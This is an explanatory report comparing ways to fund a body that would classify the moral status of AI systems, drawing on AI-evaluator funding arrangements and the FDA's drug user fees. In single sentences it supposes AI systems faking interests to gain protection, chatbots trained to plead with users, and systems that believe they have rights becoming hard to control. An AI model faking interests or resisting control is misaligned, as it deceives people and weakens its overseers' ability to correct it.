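# How to fund bodies that classify the moral status of AI systems: industry fees and public money compared

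## What a moral-status body would do and why its funding matters

An entity has moral status, or is a moral patient, when it matters morally for its own sake. Most people grant this status to humans and, to some degree, to animals that can suffer. Whether an AI system could have it is an open question, and *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) describes two ways of getting the answer wrong. People who attribute too little status may harm or neglect AI systems on an enormous scale, since the company that builds a model can run many copies of it once it is trained. People who attribute too much may divert money and care from the humans and animals who need them, and may give political power to AI systems that act against human interests. Attributing too little is often the far worse error with animals, so it is reasonable to attribute status when in doubt. Both errors could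 do grave harm in the case of AI, so it is unclear which way to err.

Some writers would have a standing institution, here called a status body, decide or advise on which AI systems merit moral consideration, and at what level. No such body is known to exist. The two nearest new organisations of 2026 do research and do not sort systems into levels of protection. The University of Toronto's Artificial Consciousness Initiative, a three-year pilot that began in the autumn with money from Longview Philanthropy, studies how to tell whether an AI system is conscious and what its ethical status would be. Reciprocal Research, a nonprofit founded by Cameron Berg, does empirical work on AI consciousness. Evidence on how to fund a status body therefore has to come from other fields, such as drug regulation, bank supervision and auditing.

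### What the body would decide

*Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025), a preprint with a deliberately provocative title, contains one worked-out scheme. An assessor scores a system from 0 to 1 on consciousness, self-awareness and agency. Thresholds divide each scale into levels, and the lowest of the three levels fixes the tier:

Tier = min (consciousness level, self-awareness level, agency level)

A system at level 2 for consciousness, level 3 for self-awareness and level 2 for agency sits in Tier 2. It gets nothing from the Tier 3 bundle until its consciousness and agency scores both reach level 3.

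| Tier | What the system has | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | No discernible consciousness, self-awareness or agency | Ordinary property, with no protection of its own |
| 2. Agent | Some autonomous decision-making, no consciousness | Property; the owner's liability grows with the system's autonomy |
| 3. Sentient system | Basic consciousness, including a capacity to feel benefit and harm | Property, with protections like those of animal welfare law; the owner needs a justifiable reason to destroy it |
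| 4. Slave | Fully independent operation | Property, but the owner may not deactivate or destroy it |
| 5. Second-class citizen | Consciousness, self-awareness and agency at human level or above | A legal person that can own things and make contracts, but cannot vote, or reproduce without government permission |

The preprint puts nearly all current language models in Tier 2, beside self-driving cars and robot vacuum cleaners, although its lowest-level rule would put a system with no consciousness in Tier 1. It resolves this conflict by giving such systems Tier 1's empty set of rights and Tier 2's liability. The thresholds have no numerical values apart from a toy example that divides the self-awareness scale into thirds, and no existing test produces a consciousness score for the formula.

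A regulator would do all of that. The preprint proposes that governments create dedicated bodies to enforce the thresholds, monitor the welfare of AI systems and mediate disputes over rights, staffed by ethicists, technologists, lawyers and sociologists. These bodies would publish the requirements and the results, and reassess systems regularly, since a system's status can fall as well as rise. The proposal includes no budget or source of income. That is a serious gap, because a funder has much more to gain from pressuring a tester who decides where the thresholds lie than from pressuring one who only takes a measurement.

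A body's workload depends on its aim. The blog post *Three kinds of digital minds governance* uses "digital minds" for AI systems that merit moral consideration for their own sake, and distinguishes three aims for governing them. A preventive regime tries to stop anyone from creating digital minds, which requires agreed indicators, monitoring and a means of enforcement. A protective regime allows them to exist but guards their basic interests, such as avoiding pointless suffering, so it must also work out what those interests are and whether owners respect them. An integrative regime gives them a place in markets, courts or elections and has to build the institutions for it. A committee that only advised a government on prevention might be small and cheap, while a protective regulator would have to pay for surveillance for as long as the systems ran.

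### Ways to pay, and three ways to fail

A user fee is a charge that a firm pays for a service or decision it asks for. Drug companies, for example, pay the US Food and Drug Administration fees to review their applications. A levy is compulsory for all firms in an industry, whether or not they ask for a decision. An appropriation is public money that a legislature grants, usually for one year. An endowment is a sum of money, often held in trust, that funds a body through its returns or by being spent gradually. In a pooled fund, many payers put in money, and an administrator they do not control spends it. These can overlap, since a levy can feed a pooled fund and an appropriation can top up user fees.

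The fee base is the set of firms, or the quantity such as revenue, on which a fee or levy is charged. A reserve is money that a body sets aside for years when its income drops. "Assessed party pays" means that the firm being assessed chooses and pays its assessor, an arrangement known in credit rating as "issuer pays".

A body can fail through insolvency, dependence or capture, and the remedies differ. A body is insolvent when it cannot meet its costs through bad years, disputes and political change. It is dependent when a payer can raise, cut or withhold its income in response to its decisions. A public body is captured when its decisions shift steadily towards the interests of those it oversees.

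An endowed body whose investments collapse is insolvent, even if nobody has pressured it. A body with one rich and patient patron may stay solvent for decades but be dependent the whole time. Capture doesn't require payments, because assessors who get all their technical information from developers, or who hope to work for them next, may come to see things as developers do. A payer may also have power over a body for years without using it, in which case the body is dependent but not captured. Dependence is easier for a body's designers to spot, because it is visible in the statute or contract before the first decision, whereas capture shows up later, in a pattern of decisions whose meaning people will dispute.

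Nothing in the definition of dependence limits it to companies. A legislature that grants money each year is a payer too.

### What developers stand to gain and lose

A high classification would usually cost a developer money. Under the tier scheme, a company could no longer retire a Tier 3 model without a good reason, could not switch off a Tier 4 model at all, and would lose a Tier 5 model as an asset. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* lists ways developers might respond: they might resist, move the work to another jurisdiction, or hide the indicators that assessors look for. They might also remove the indicators but leave the morally relevant features in place, which would be worse because an honest test would then miss those features. AI systems could also fake interests to gain protection.

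Some developers might welcome a high classification. Tony Rost, who directs the organisation The Harder Problem, argues in his Regulatory Review essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) that companies could use claims about moral status to resist regulation or shift liability. *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* (Naaman and Pasquale, 2026) argues more harshly that once people concede that AI is conscious, those in power can create consciousness at whim, protect it and deflect their own wrongdoing onto it.

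The tier scheme suggests when that manoeuvre would work. Up to Tier 4, the owner is liable for harm the system does, and this liability rises with the system's agency, so promotion from Tier 2 to Tier 4 would increase a developer's exposure. A company could plausibly blame somebody else only in Tier 5, where the system stops being property. A looser scheme that protected the system without giving its owner matching duties would let companies shift the blame much earlier.

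There is less evidence for the marketing motive. A product that seems to feel something may keep its customers longer, and Naaman and Pasquale point out that a developer can easily train a chatbot to plead with a user who is about to leave. Many groups hostile to AI already see talk of AI consciousness as part of the industry's hype. Every time a body that depended on developers' money classified a system highly, it would face the suspicion that the developer had sought moral status for its product in order to sell it. None of this shows that any company has done so.

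Developers also disagree with one another. Anthropic, which funds some research on AI welfare, published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 that calls questions about Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain". In February it interviewed a retired model, Opus 3, about its preferences. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division, thinks this is dangerous. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) writes that AI systems are "internally hollow" and should have no rights or entitlement to welfare. He argues that consciousness is probably confined to living things and that a system which believes it has rights may be impossible to control. If Microsoft and Anthropic both paid into a status body's fund, they would want opposite answers. That would give the body some protection, though not much if one payer supplied most of the money.

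Anthropic trains Claude on a text that expresses uncertainty about Claude's status, so Suleyman argues that Claude's own expressions of uncertainty are not evidence of anything. A company could just as easily train a model to deny that it has feelings. His complaint matters to a status body even if he is wrong about consciousness, because the company being assessed shapes part of the evidence and, under some funding arrangements, would also pay the assessor.

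### What legislators stand to gain and lose

Public funding would shift control of the budget from developers to legislators, and many US state legislators have already taken a side. The Regulatory Review counts at least nine state legislatures that had enacted or introduced measures to deny AI systems personhood, consciousness or moral status by June 2026. Idaho enacted such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI from the definition of "person" in the state code; the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) lists votes of 26 to 6 and 93 to 2. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI personhood by 94 to 2 in March, but the Senate let it stall, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Support for these measures is not limited to one party. *Proposed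 Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, proposed the Kentucky bill in September.

The wording of these laws makes a large difference to a status body. Idaho's statute, as reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Cruelty laws still protect animals in Idaho, so a statute of this kind leaves room for Tiers 3 and 4, where AI systems remain property, but rules out Tier 5. Ohio's House Bill 469 would go much further. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), it would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, leading a company, owning property or bearing liability. If it passed, an Ohio body that placed a system in Tier 3 would be contradicting state law. A Missouri bill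 contains a similar declaration.

The sponsors' reasons are mixed. Ohio's Representative Claggett appeals to the belief that God made humans in his image, and also to liability. News From The States quotes him as wanting courts to find the human at fault and not "some machine that somebody hid behind". In Washington State, Representative Hunter Abell introduced his bill three months after voters in Everett gave a river legal rights, and the bill lists AI alongside atmospheric gases and the weather. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied the same eleven categories from Utah's law. Rost concludes that most of these states never debated AI consciousness on its own terms. If so, the votes are a poor guide to how legislators would treat a budget request from a status body, though they give little reason to expect support.

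His main objection is that the laws settle a question that researchers consider open. He grants that no present system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, but in a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the measures he reviewed expires or provides for a scientific review.

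Other writers give fuller arguments against AI personhood than the bills do. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that the kind of personhood humans have requires a unified, lasting consciousness with strong positive and negative experiences. They think current neural networks probably have no consciousness, and would have the wrong kind if they had any. They also oppose giving AI the more limited personhood of companies, which Delaware is exploring through a company-like entity that an AI agent would run alone. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, explains that companies have gained many rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and that an AI in charge of one would inherit them. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, takes nearly the opposite position and treats basic private-law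 rights for AI as a necessary foundation for later regulation.

Hoel and Aguirre's programme would need something close to a status body. They want AI systems to be registered and developers to adopt "qualiaphobic" networks, meaning designs with minimal capacity to host consciousness. Somebody would have to judge which designs qualify, and developers would have a financial stake in the decision. Naaman and Pasquale reject such classification. They argue that tests can measure what a system does, but that calling the result consciousness is always partly a choice of values, and that society should choose to treat AI as not conscious. On that view, a status body's public mandate matters more than its expertise, which is at least a reason to be wary of funding one through industry fees.

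In interviews with 29 experts between February and April 2026, almost all opposed legislating on digital minds for now; a few had mixed views, and one was in favour. All 27 who discussed the state bills had concerns about them, though many expected the bills to have little effect. The interviewers chose people whose work already bore on the subject, so the results reflect a small field and are weak evidence of what experts at large think. They still matter for funding, because a compulsory levy requires a statute and an appropriation requires a legislative vote. If it is too early for either, a status body founded soon would have to rely on gifts, an endowment, voluntary contributions or fees that developers agree to pay.

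### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

The label on a source of money is a poor guide to the pressure that comes with it. Five questions get closer.

1. Who sets the amount? A developer that negotiates its own charge can press for a lower one after an unwelcome decision. A body that sets its own charges escapes this and can cover its costs, but payers will reasonably ask what stops it from growing. If a legislature sets the figure, the bargaining moves there, and developers can lobby.

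2. Can a payer refuse or leave? A firm escapes a user fee by not applying, unless the law forbids it to sell without a decision. It escapes a levy only by leaving the industry or the jurisdiction, and software companies can move more easily than mines. A voluntary contributor can simply stop.

3. Does income vary with the number or the outcome of decisions? Suppose a body charges $100,000 a year for every system in Tier 3 or above, to pay for monitoring. Moving five systems up from Tier 2 would then bring in another $500,000 a year, and the body would have a financial reason to find consciousness. A fee for each assessment has a different fault: it rewards volume, and developers who can choose when to apply may stay away from a strict assessor. A levy on revenue breaks both links.

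4. Who can cut the money, and how fast? A legislature can do it at the next annual budget and a philanthropist at the end of a grant. Nobody can easily take back an endowment, although a bad market can shrink it. A reserve that covers a year's costs changes the answer, because a threat that takes a year to bite leaves time to find other money.

5. What priorities come attached? Money can arrive with deadlines, targets or forbidden subjects. In 1996 the US Congress passed the Dickey Amendment, which barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to "advocate or promote gun control". The amendment did not ban research on gun violence, yet funding for that research fell by 96 per cent and the drought lasted 24 years, Rost writes in The Regulatory Review. He concedes that the AI personhood bills put no conditions on research money, so the parallel is loose. It would be much closer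 for a status body that lived on an annual appropriation, since a legislature could attach such a condition in one sentence of a budget bill.

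## How checks on AI developers are paid for today

Nobody yet pays for a body that classifies the moral status of AI systems, but developers and private donors already pay for work that resembles parts of its job. A little of this work concerns AI welfare, which covers whether AI systems have interests of their own and how people should treat them if they do. Far more money goes into safety evaluation, which doesn't address moral status but is the best guide to how developers pay outsiders to assess them when no law specifies how.

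### Who pays for AI welfare research

Anthropic hired Kyle Fish in 2024 as its first full-time researcher on AI welfare. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, which Fish co-wrote, came out on the day the hire became public, according to Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously*. Google DeepMind had recently advertised for a scientist to work on machine cognition and consciousness, among other questions. The paper Fish co-wrote urged every AI company to appoint an "AI welfare officer". An employee in that post can study models that outsiders never see. But this is also the purest form of "assessed party pays", because the employer pays the salary, assigns the questions and can end the job.

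Anthropic also paid for early outside research behind *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a joint project of the non-profit Eleos AI and a centre at New York University, and then hired an author. That doesn't show that the money shaped the paper's conclusions, which are cautious, and it is hard to say which way a developer would have wanted to push them. Still, a status body could not accept that kind of history with a firm whose systems it classified.

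Eleos is probably the closest thing to an outside assessor of AI welfare, and it is tiny. Luisa Rodriguez put its staff at three when introducing a November 2025 interview with its founder, Robert Long. A 2026 job advertisement, Eleos' *Research Scientist*, offered between $201,634 and $428,982 a year and gave "prerelease evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview", an Anthropic model, as an example of the work. The recruitment site listed four employees. Four researchers on that scale would earn between $0.8 million and $1.7 million a year in total, so one $400,000 contract would cover roughly a quarter to a half of the payroll. An organisation this small could become dependent on one client without really intending to.

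An assessor could also become dependent on a developer without taking any money. It can examine an unreleased model only if the developer grants access, and the developer can refuse next time. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that safety evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, and that the field's own conflict-of-interest standard cannot remove it.

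Philanthropy puts some distance between developers and assessors, but some of the money still comes from developers' employees. The clearest figures come from Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32 per cent of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

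People who work for two developers supplied 38 per cent of the income of an organisation that evaluates developers. This dependence is weaker than a contract would create, because individual donors would find it hard to act together to punish an unwelcome finding. The bigger worry is solvency. If much of the donors' wealth is in AI shares, a fall in the market would shrink many gifts at once. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a further $40 billion a year in philanthropic money depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public.

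Transluce's policy follows AEF-1, a standard for the field written by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that wealthy donors, their foundations and a steady exchange of staff tie these organisations to the industry they evaluate. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 doesn't cover recent employment at a developer or a pending job offer, and that it allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These ties are not evidence that any particular evaluation was wrong, but a status body funded by donations would need stricter rules. It could start by publishing a list of its donors' shareholdings, which would cost little.

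### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let "embedded" evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The first is the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Its staff will evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses, assess their alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the aims their developers intended) and test their safeguards. The listed tasks all concern safety, and none covers moral status.

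Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in "building capacity" over five years. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) adds the two sums, for an average of $400 million a year. This total is what the companies expect to spend on developing this kind of work, and half of it is Accenture's own money, so it is not the price of Accenture's assessments. Anthropic's half, about $200 million a year, is still more than a hundred times the highest payroll estimate for Eleos above.

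Accenture was already a business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies would form an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on the model (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture also agreed to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, available to tens of thousands of its developers. This is now the tool's largest deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture therefore buys Claude, helps clients use it and assesses it. A damaging finding would hurt a line of business that Accenture has spent heavily to build, even if its fee for the assessment were safe.

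On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant commercial business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Accenture plainly fails the second condition. Some signatories run organisations that compete for evaluation work, so they would benefit from a rule that excludes large consultancies. The rule is still sensible, because a company could punish an evaluator by cutting the other business while leaving the evaluation contract in place.

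Anthropic's announcement acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. In the meantime, Anthropic pays for evaluation directly. Its admission has some value, since a company gains little by criticizing its own arrangement, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to paying into a fund if somebody sets one up.

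This arrangement favours the developer on most of the five questions from the previous section. Anthropic and Accenture settle the amount between themselves, and no law obliges Anthropic to hire an evaluator. Five years is much longer than the term of an annual appropriation, but the companies have only said what they expect to spend, and Anthropic could reduce its share at any time unless the contract forbids it. Accenture's income could depend on its findings even under a flat fee, because Anthropic has a say in whether the agreement continues and how generous the wider partnership is. Anthropic also helped to choose the topics on which it is assessed. If it asked Accenture to examine Claude's moral status next year, it could withdraw the request the year after.

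OpenAI's experience suggests that companies can also weaken voluntary promises. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic in pledging embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, among them METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose its assessors well but argues that the agreements fall short of the pledge. He also notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to act, so nobody can hold it to the original terms. Having four assessors makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad finding, because the others might report it too, but the developer can still drop the strictest one and have three left.

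### Could an auditor gain independence from having several clients?

Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, want research organisations to commit publicly to a set of principles, either voluntarily or because investors and funders insist. An outside auditor could check whether the organisations keep these commitments. Butlin and Lappas argue that such an auditor could stay more independent by serving several competing companies.

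The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose an auditor's income just covers its costs, its clients all pay the same amount, and it holds one year's costs in reserve. If it loses its only client, the reserve lasts a year. If it loses one of two clients, its income halves and the reserve lasts two years. If it loses one of five, its income falls by a fifth and the reserve lasts five years, which is plenty of time to find a replacement. Competition also helps, because each client wants the auditor to be strict with its rivals and will complain if they get an easier test.

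Auditors of AI developers have very few potential clients. The AI Evaluator Forum letter welcomed calls for embedded evaluators from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and from Elon Musk, who controls xAI. Five is therefore a reasonable guess at how many large clients an auditor could hope for in the near term. If one auditor served all five on equal terms, it would be fairly safe from pressure by any one of them. If three auditors divided the market, they would average fewer than two clients each and mostly lose that protection. Having several clients therefore protects an auditor best when it has a monopoly, but a private monopoly would need its own regulator.

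Companies are also unlikely to pay equal amounts. If the auditor charged each company according to its revenue and one company supplied half of the auditor's income, losing that company would do as much damage as losing one of two equal clients, however many small clients remained.

Classifying moral status raises a further problem of its own. The big developers build broadly similar systems, so a test that put one company's model in Tier 3 would probably put the others' there too. All five would then face the same costs, and they could press for a softer test together or leave together. Safety findings are less likely to unite them, because a bad safeguard may be specific to one company. The disagreement between Anthropic and Microsoft over AI welfare would make a united front harder, but an auditor's funding shouldn't depend on that disagreement lasting.

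Accenture has partnerships with both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechInformed, so it doesn't depend on a single developer. But it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and the two partnerships give it a stake in the industry as a whole.

A wider market would strengthen Butlin and Lappas's suggestion. Their principles are also meant for universities, independent researchers and national institutes, which would add many clients but little money. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would like evaluators to serve businesses that use AI as well as the companies that build it. They cite a survey in which 91 per cent of North American respondents worked for organisations that use AI in at least one business function. Such businesses might well pay for status assessments if the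 law protected some systems. A hospital, for example, would want to know whether it could delete a model it no longer needed. No single hospital could threaten the assessor's income, but nearly all of them would hope to be told that deletion was allowed.

### Audits under the new laws

When audits are compulsory, developers cannot choose to go without an auditor. Several American states and members of Congress have moved toward compulsory audits, as Kalkar and colleagues show in a survey of legislation up to October 2026. The table lists the main measures from that survey. "Frontier" developers are those that train the most capable general-purpose models.

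| Measure | Status | Who must undergo assessment | Who approves the assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | Nobody; a pilot with up to five assessors | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No named agency; auditors must be competent and "financially independent" |
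| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | Nobody | Attorney General |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Developers of frontier models, twice a year | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Department of Commerce |

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring AI developers to undergo audits by "financially independent" auditors. A company that must be audited by law normally hires and pays the auditor, unless the law provides another payer. If developers pay their auditors in Illinois, "financially independent" would have to mean something narrower than taking no money from the developer, such as owning no shares in it or having no other large contracts with it. If it means having no other large contracts, Accenture's Claude business could disqualify it from auditing Anthropic.

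Requiring developers to buy an audit every year also gives auditors as a group a dependable income. An individual auditor's income is still insecure because a dissatisfied developer can switch to another auditor, and evidence from other industries suggests that assessors soften their findings for clients who can switch. A state could make an auditor's income depend less on pleasing its clients by assigning auditors to developers, or by collecting the money itself. Kalkar and colleagues favour a common fund that would separate those who pay from those who evaluate.

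California offers official designation to qualified assessors but doesn't require anyone to use them, so designation brings credibility without guaranteed income. Connecticut gives companies a reason to buy an assessment, since those that pass can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. That might attract enough customers to keep an assessor solvent, but the customers would be paying for a pass. This incentive would be worse for a body that classifies moral status, because a developer facing a lawsuit over its treatment of a model would pay well for a certificate that the model had no moral status and would have no use for a finding that it did.

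The Great American AI Act draft would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without such protection, a large developer could bankrupt a small assessor through legal fees alone. The AI Evaluator Forum letter also calls for protection against retaliatory litigation. A body that classifies the moral status of AI systems would probably need similar protection, or a reserve large enough to fight several cases at once.

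None of this money would currently go to a body that classifies the moral status of AI systems, because the measures deal with safety and risk. Illinois and both federal proposals focus on catastrophic risks. But Ohio's bill would let licensed assessors choose which risks to assess, so one of them might choose the risk of mistreating an AI system, unless Ohio first passes its nonsentience bill.

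## How drug companies came to fund the US drug regulator

Drug companies pay for most of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) work of reviewing new medicines, on terms that Congress sets in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA). An AI developer today can negotiate its assessor's pay and decline to renew the contract, but a drug company cannot do either with the FDA. The arrangement has lasted more than thirty years, through budget cuts, mass layoffs and a long government shutdown.

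### The bargain of 1992

In the late 1980s the FDA took a median of 29 months to approve a new drug. Dabrowska and Thaul (2018) recount in *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, a Congressional Research Service report, that everybody involved thought this was too slow. Patient advocates said people could die waiting for a drug under review, and manufacturers said delay made it harder to recover their research costs. The FDA blamed a shortage of scientists, and it could not afford to hire more.

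For decades, the FDA had been asking Congress for permission to charge fees. Drug companies generally opposed the idea because they feared that the Treasury would use the money to reduce the federal debt and that reviews would be no faster. David Kessler, then the FDA's commissioner, won them over by promising that the agency would accept target times for finishing its reviews and that the fees would add to its funding from Congress rather than replace it.

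The fees gave the FDA money to hire reviewers, and faster reviews let companies start selling their drugs sooner. During the 1992 debate, the agency estimated that each month of delay cost a manufacturer $10 million on average. Companies paid about $329 million in fees over the first five years, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. By the FDA's estimate, the industry would have recovered that amount if the fees had brought 33 drugs to market one month sooner. The estimate came from an agency that wanted the fees, but they would still have been a good deal for companies if delays cost much less than it estimated.

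The targets cover how quickly the FDA decides on an application, not whether it approves the drug. The FDA aims to act on standard applications within 10 months and on priority applications within 6. Priority applications are for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. Median approval times are now 12 and 8 months respectively, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, credits PDUFA with the whole improvement, but a comparison of two dates can't prove that. Researchers also disagree about how the deadlines affected the FDA's priorities and drug safety.

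At first the FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing drug applications. Congress extended their use to the earlier stages of drug development in 1997. The fees paid for no safety monitoring of approved drugs until 2002, a decade after the programme began, when Congress allowed it for a drug's first three years on the market. Congress removed the three-year limit in 2007.

### How the FDA sets and collects the fees

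The US government's fiscal year runs from October to September and is named after the year in which it ends. For each fiscal year, the FDA uses a formula in the statute to calculate a revenue target, starting from a base amount and adding adjustments for inflation, workload and other costs. Application fees must supply 20 per cent of the target, and annual programme fees the other 80 per cent.

A company owes the application fee when it asks the FDA to review a drug. It pays the full fee if the FDA needs clinical data to judge the drug's safety or effectiveness, and half if not. It pays the programme fee every year for each eligible product the FDA has approved, up to five fees per application.

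The FDA calculates its rates from its resource needs and the number of applications it expects (RAPS, *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*). In June 2026 it estimated a target of $1.634 billion in fees for fiscal 2027. If the number of payers matched fiscal 2025, the fee for a full application would be about $4.8 million and the annual programme fee about $470,000, up from about $4.3 million and $404,000 in fiscal 2025. These 2027 figures are estimates based on the target, whereas the official rates use the FDA's own forecast of payers.

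The application fee is sensitive to that forecast because companies pay so few of them. They paid the equivalent of 68 full application fees in fiscal 2025 but about 53 the year before. Dividing the 2027 application share by 53 would raise the fee to $6.2 million, with no change in the FDA's costs. Waivers help keep the number of paid fees low. Companies paid nothing on about 43 per cent of applications in fiscal 2025, mostly because the applications were for "orphan" drugs, which treat rare diseases, or came from small businesses.

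Programme fees make the FDA's total fee income much steadier. In fiscal 2024, application fees brought in 25 per cent less than the FDA had planned, but programme fees brought in 6 per cent more, and the total missed its target by about 0.1 per cent. Before 2018, application fees made up a third of the total, so the same percentage shortfall would have reduced it more.

The fixed target removes most of the financial reward that a yearly charge on approved drugs would otherwise give the FDA for approving them. One more product on a list of 2,781 would lower the programme fee for each product by about $170 the next year and leave the FDA's planned income unchanged. The agency also keeps its application fee if it refuses to approve a drug, since the company pays on submission. The workload adjustment gives the FDA more money when applications increase over a sustained period, but it added only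 $1.5 million to the fiscal 2025 target. A status body that charged for monitoring systems given a high classification could copy this design by fixing the total first and letting the number of those systems determine only how developers divide it.

The FDA pools the fees, so no company pays directly for its own reviewer's time. The agency must also keep a reserve of at least 10 weeks' operating costs, and it must lower the next year's fees if the reserve would exceed 14 weeks' costs.

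### How much of the FDA the fees pay for

Companies' fees paid for $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion drug review programme in fiscal 2025, or 77 per cent. Fees cover a smaller share of the FDA's whole budget because taxpayers fund most of its work on food and much of its work on devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026), fees of every kind make up $3.64 billion of the agency's $7.07 billion budget for fiscal 2026, or just over half. Prescription drug fees alone make up about 22 per cent of the budget.

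The change since the early years is clearest in the FDA's human drugs budget, which covers more than the review of new medicines. Since fiscal 2013, that budget has also included fees from makers of generic drugs.

| Fiscal year | Public money ($ million) | Fees ($ million) | Fees as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 215 | 23 | 10% |
| 2003 | 274 | 130 | 32% |
| 2013 | 439 | 602 | 58% |
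| 2017 | 492 | 837 | 63% |
| 2026 | 685 | 1,813 | 73% |

Congress kept its side of the bargain in the narrow sense that it continued to provide public money, which roughly tripled before adjustment for inflation. But fees, which were meant to supplement that money, grew nearly eightyfold and became the main source of income.

### Why the parties negotiate every five years

The FDA's power to collect these fees expires every five years. The renewal known as PDUFA VII covers fiscal 2023 to 2027, and PDUFA VIII would cover 2028 to 2032. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry's trade associations, chiefly PhRMA and BIO. The result is a "commitment letter", in which the FDA promises review times, meetings, guidance and other improvements that the fees will support. The agency publishes the letter for comment, revises it if necessary and sends it to Congress with its recommendations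 for the law. Congress must then pass a law to renew the fees.

The fee law expires every five years, which gives Congress a regular chance to change a bad arrangement. Each renewal also lets companies press, through their trade association, for slower growth in the whole programme, though no single company can lower its own fees after an unwelcome decision.

Patients and consumers have a much smaller part in these talks. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 sessions with industry between 4 November 2025 and 8 January 2026, and three with other groups over almost the same period. Many of the industry sessions dealt with technical details, so the ratio overstates the difference in influence, though the difference is still large. The FDA (2026) reports that participants at an April 2026 meeting complained that the proposed deal did not measure whether fees were producing safer drugs.

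Drug fees come from thousands of products, whereas perhaps five large developers would supply most of the income of a body that classifies the moral status of AI systems. Each developer could take part directly in fee negotiations, so negotiating with the industry would be close to negotiating with the firms under assessment.

### The trigger that ties fees to public money

Congress wrote Kessler's promise about public money into three conditions, known as "triggers". The FDA may collect and spend drug fees in a given year only if:

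- its total appropriation for salaries and expenses is at least as large as in fiscal 1997, after an inflation adjustment;
- that year's appropriation act specifies the fee amounts;
- it spends at least as much public money on drug review as in fiscal 1997, again after an inflation adjustment.

Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on reviews, with $25 million from public money and $75 million from fees. The law requires it to spend at least $20 million of public money on them.

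| | Normal year | Small cut | Larger cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money spent on reviews | $25m | $21m | $18m |
| Fees the agency may collect | $75m | $75m | $0 |
| Total income | $100m | $96m | $18m |

A cut of $4 million costs the agency $4 million. A cut of $7 million costs it $82 million, because it takes the fees down too. (The real law tolerates a small shortfall, but not one of 10 per cent.)

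In fiscal 2025, the FDA's total appropriation was $3.52 billion and the minimum for collecting fees was $1.59 billion, so Congress would have had to cut the appropriation by more than half to stop the fees. The FDA was closer to the minimum for spending on drug review. It spent $399 million and needed to spend $288 million, so a 28 per cent fall would also have stopped the fees.

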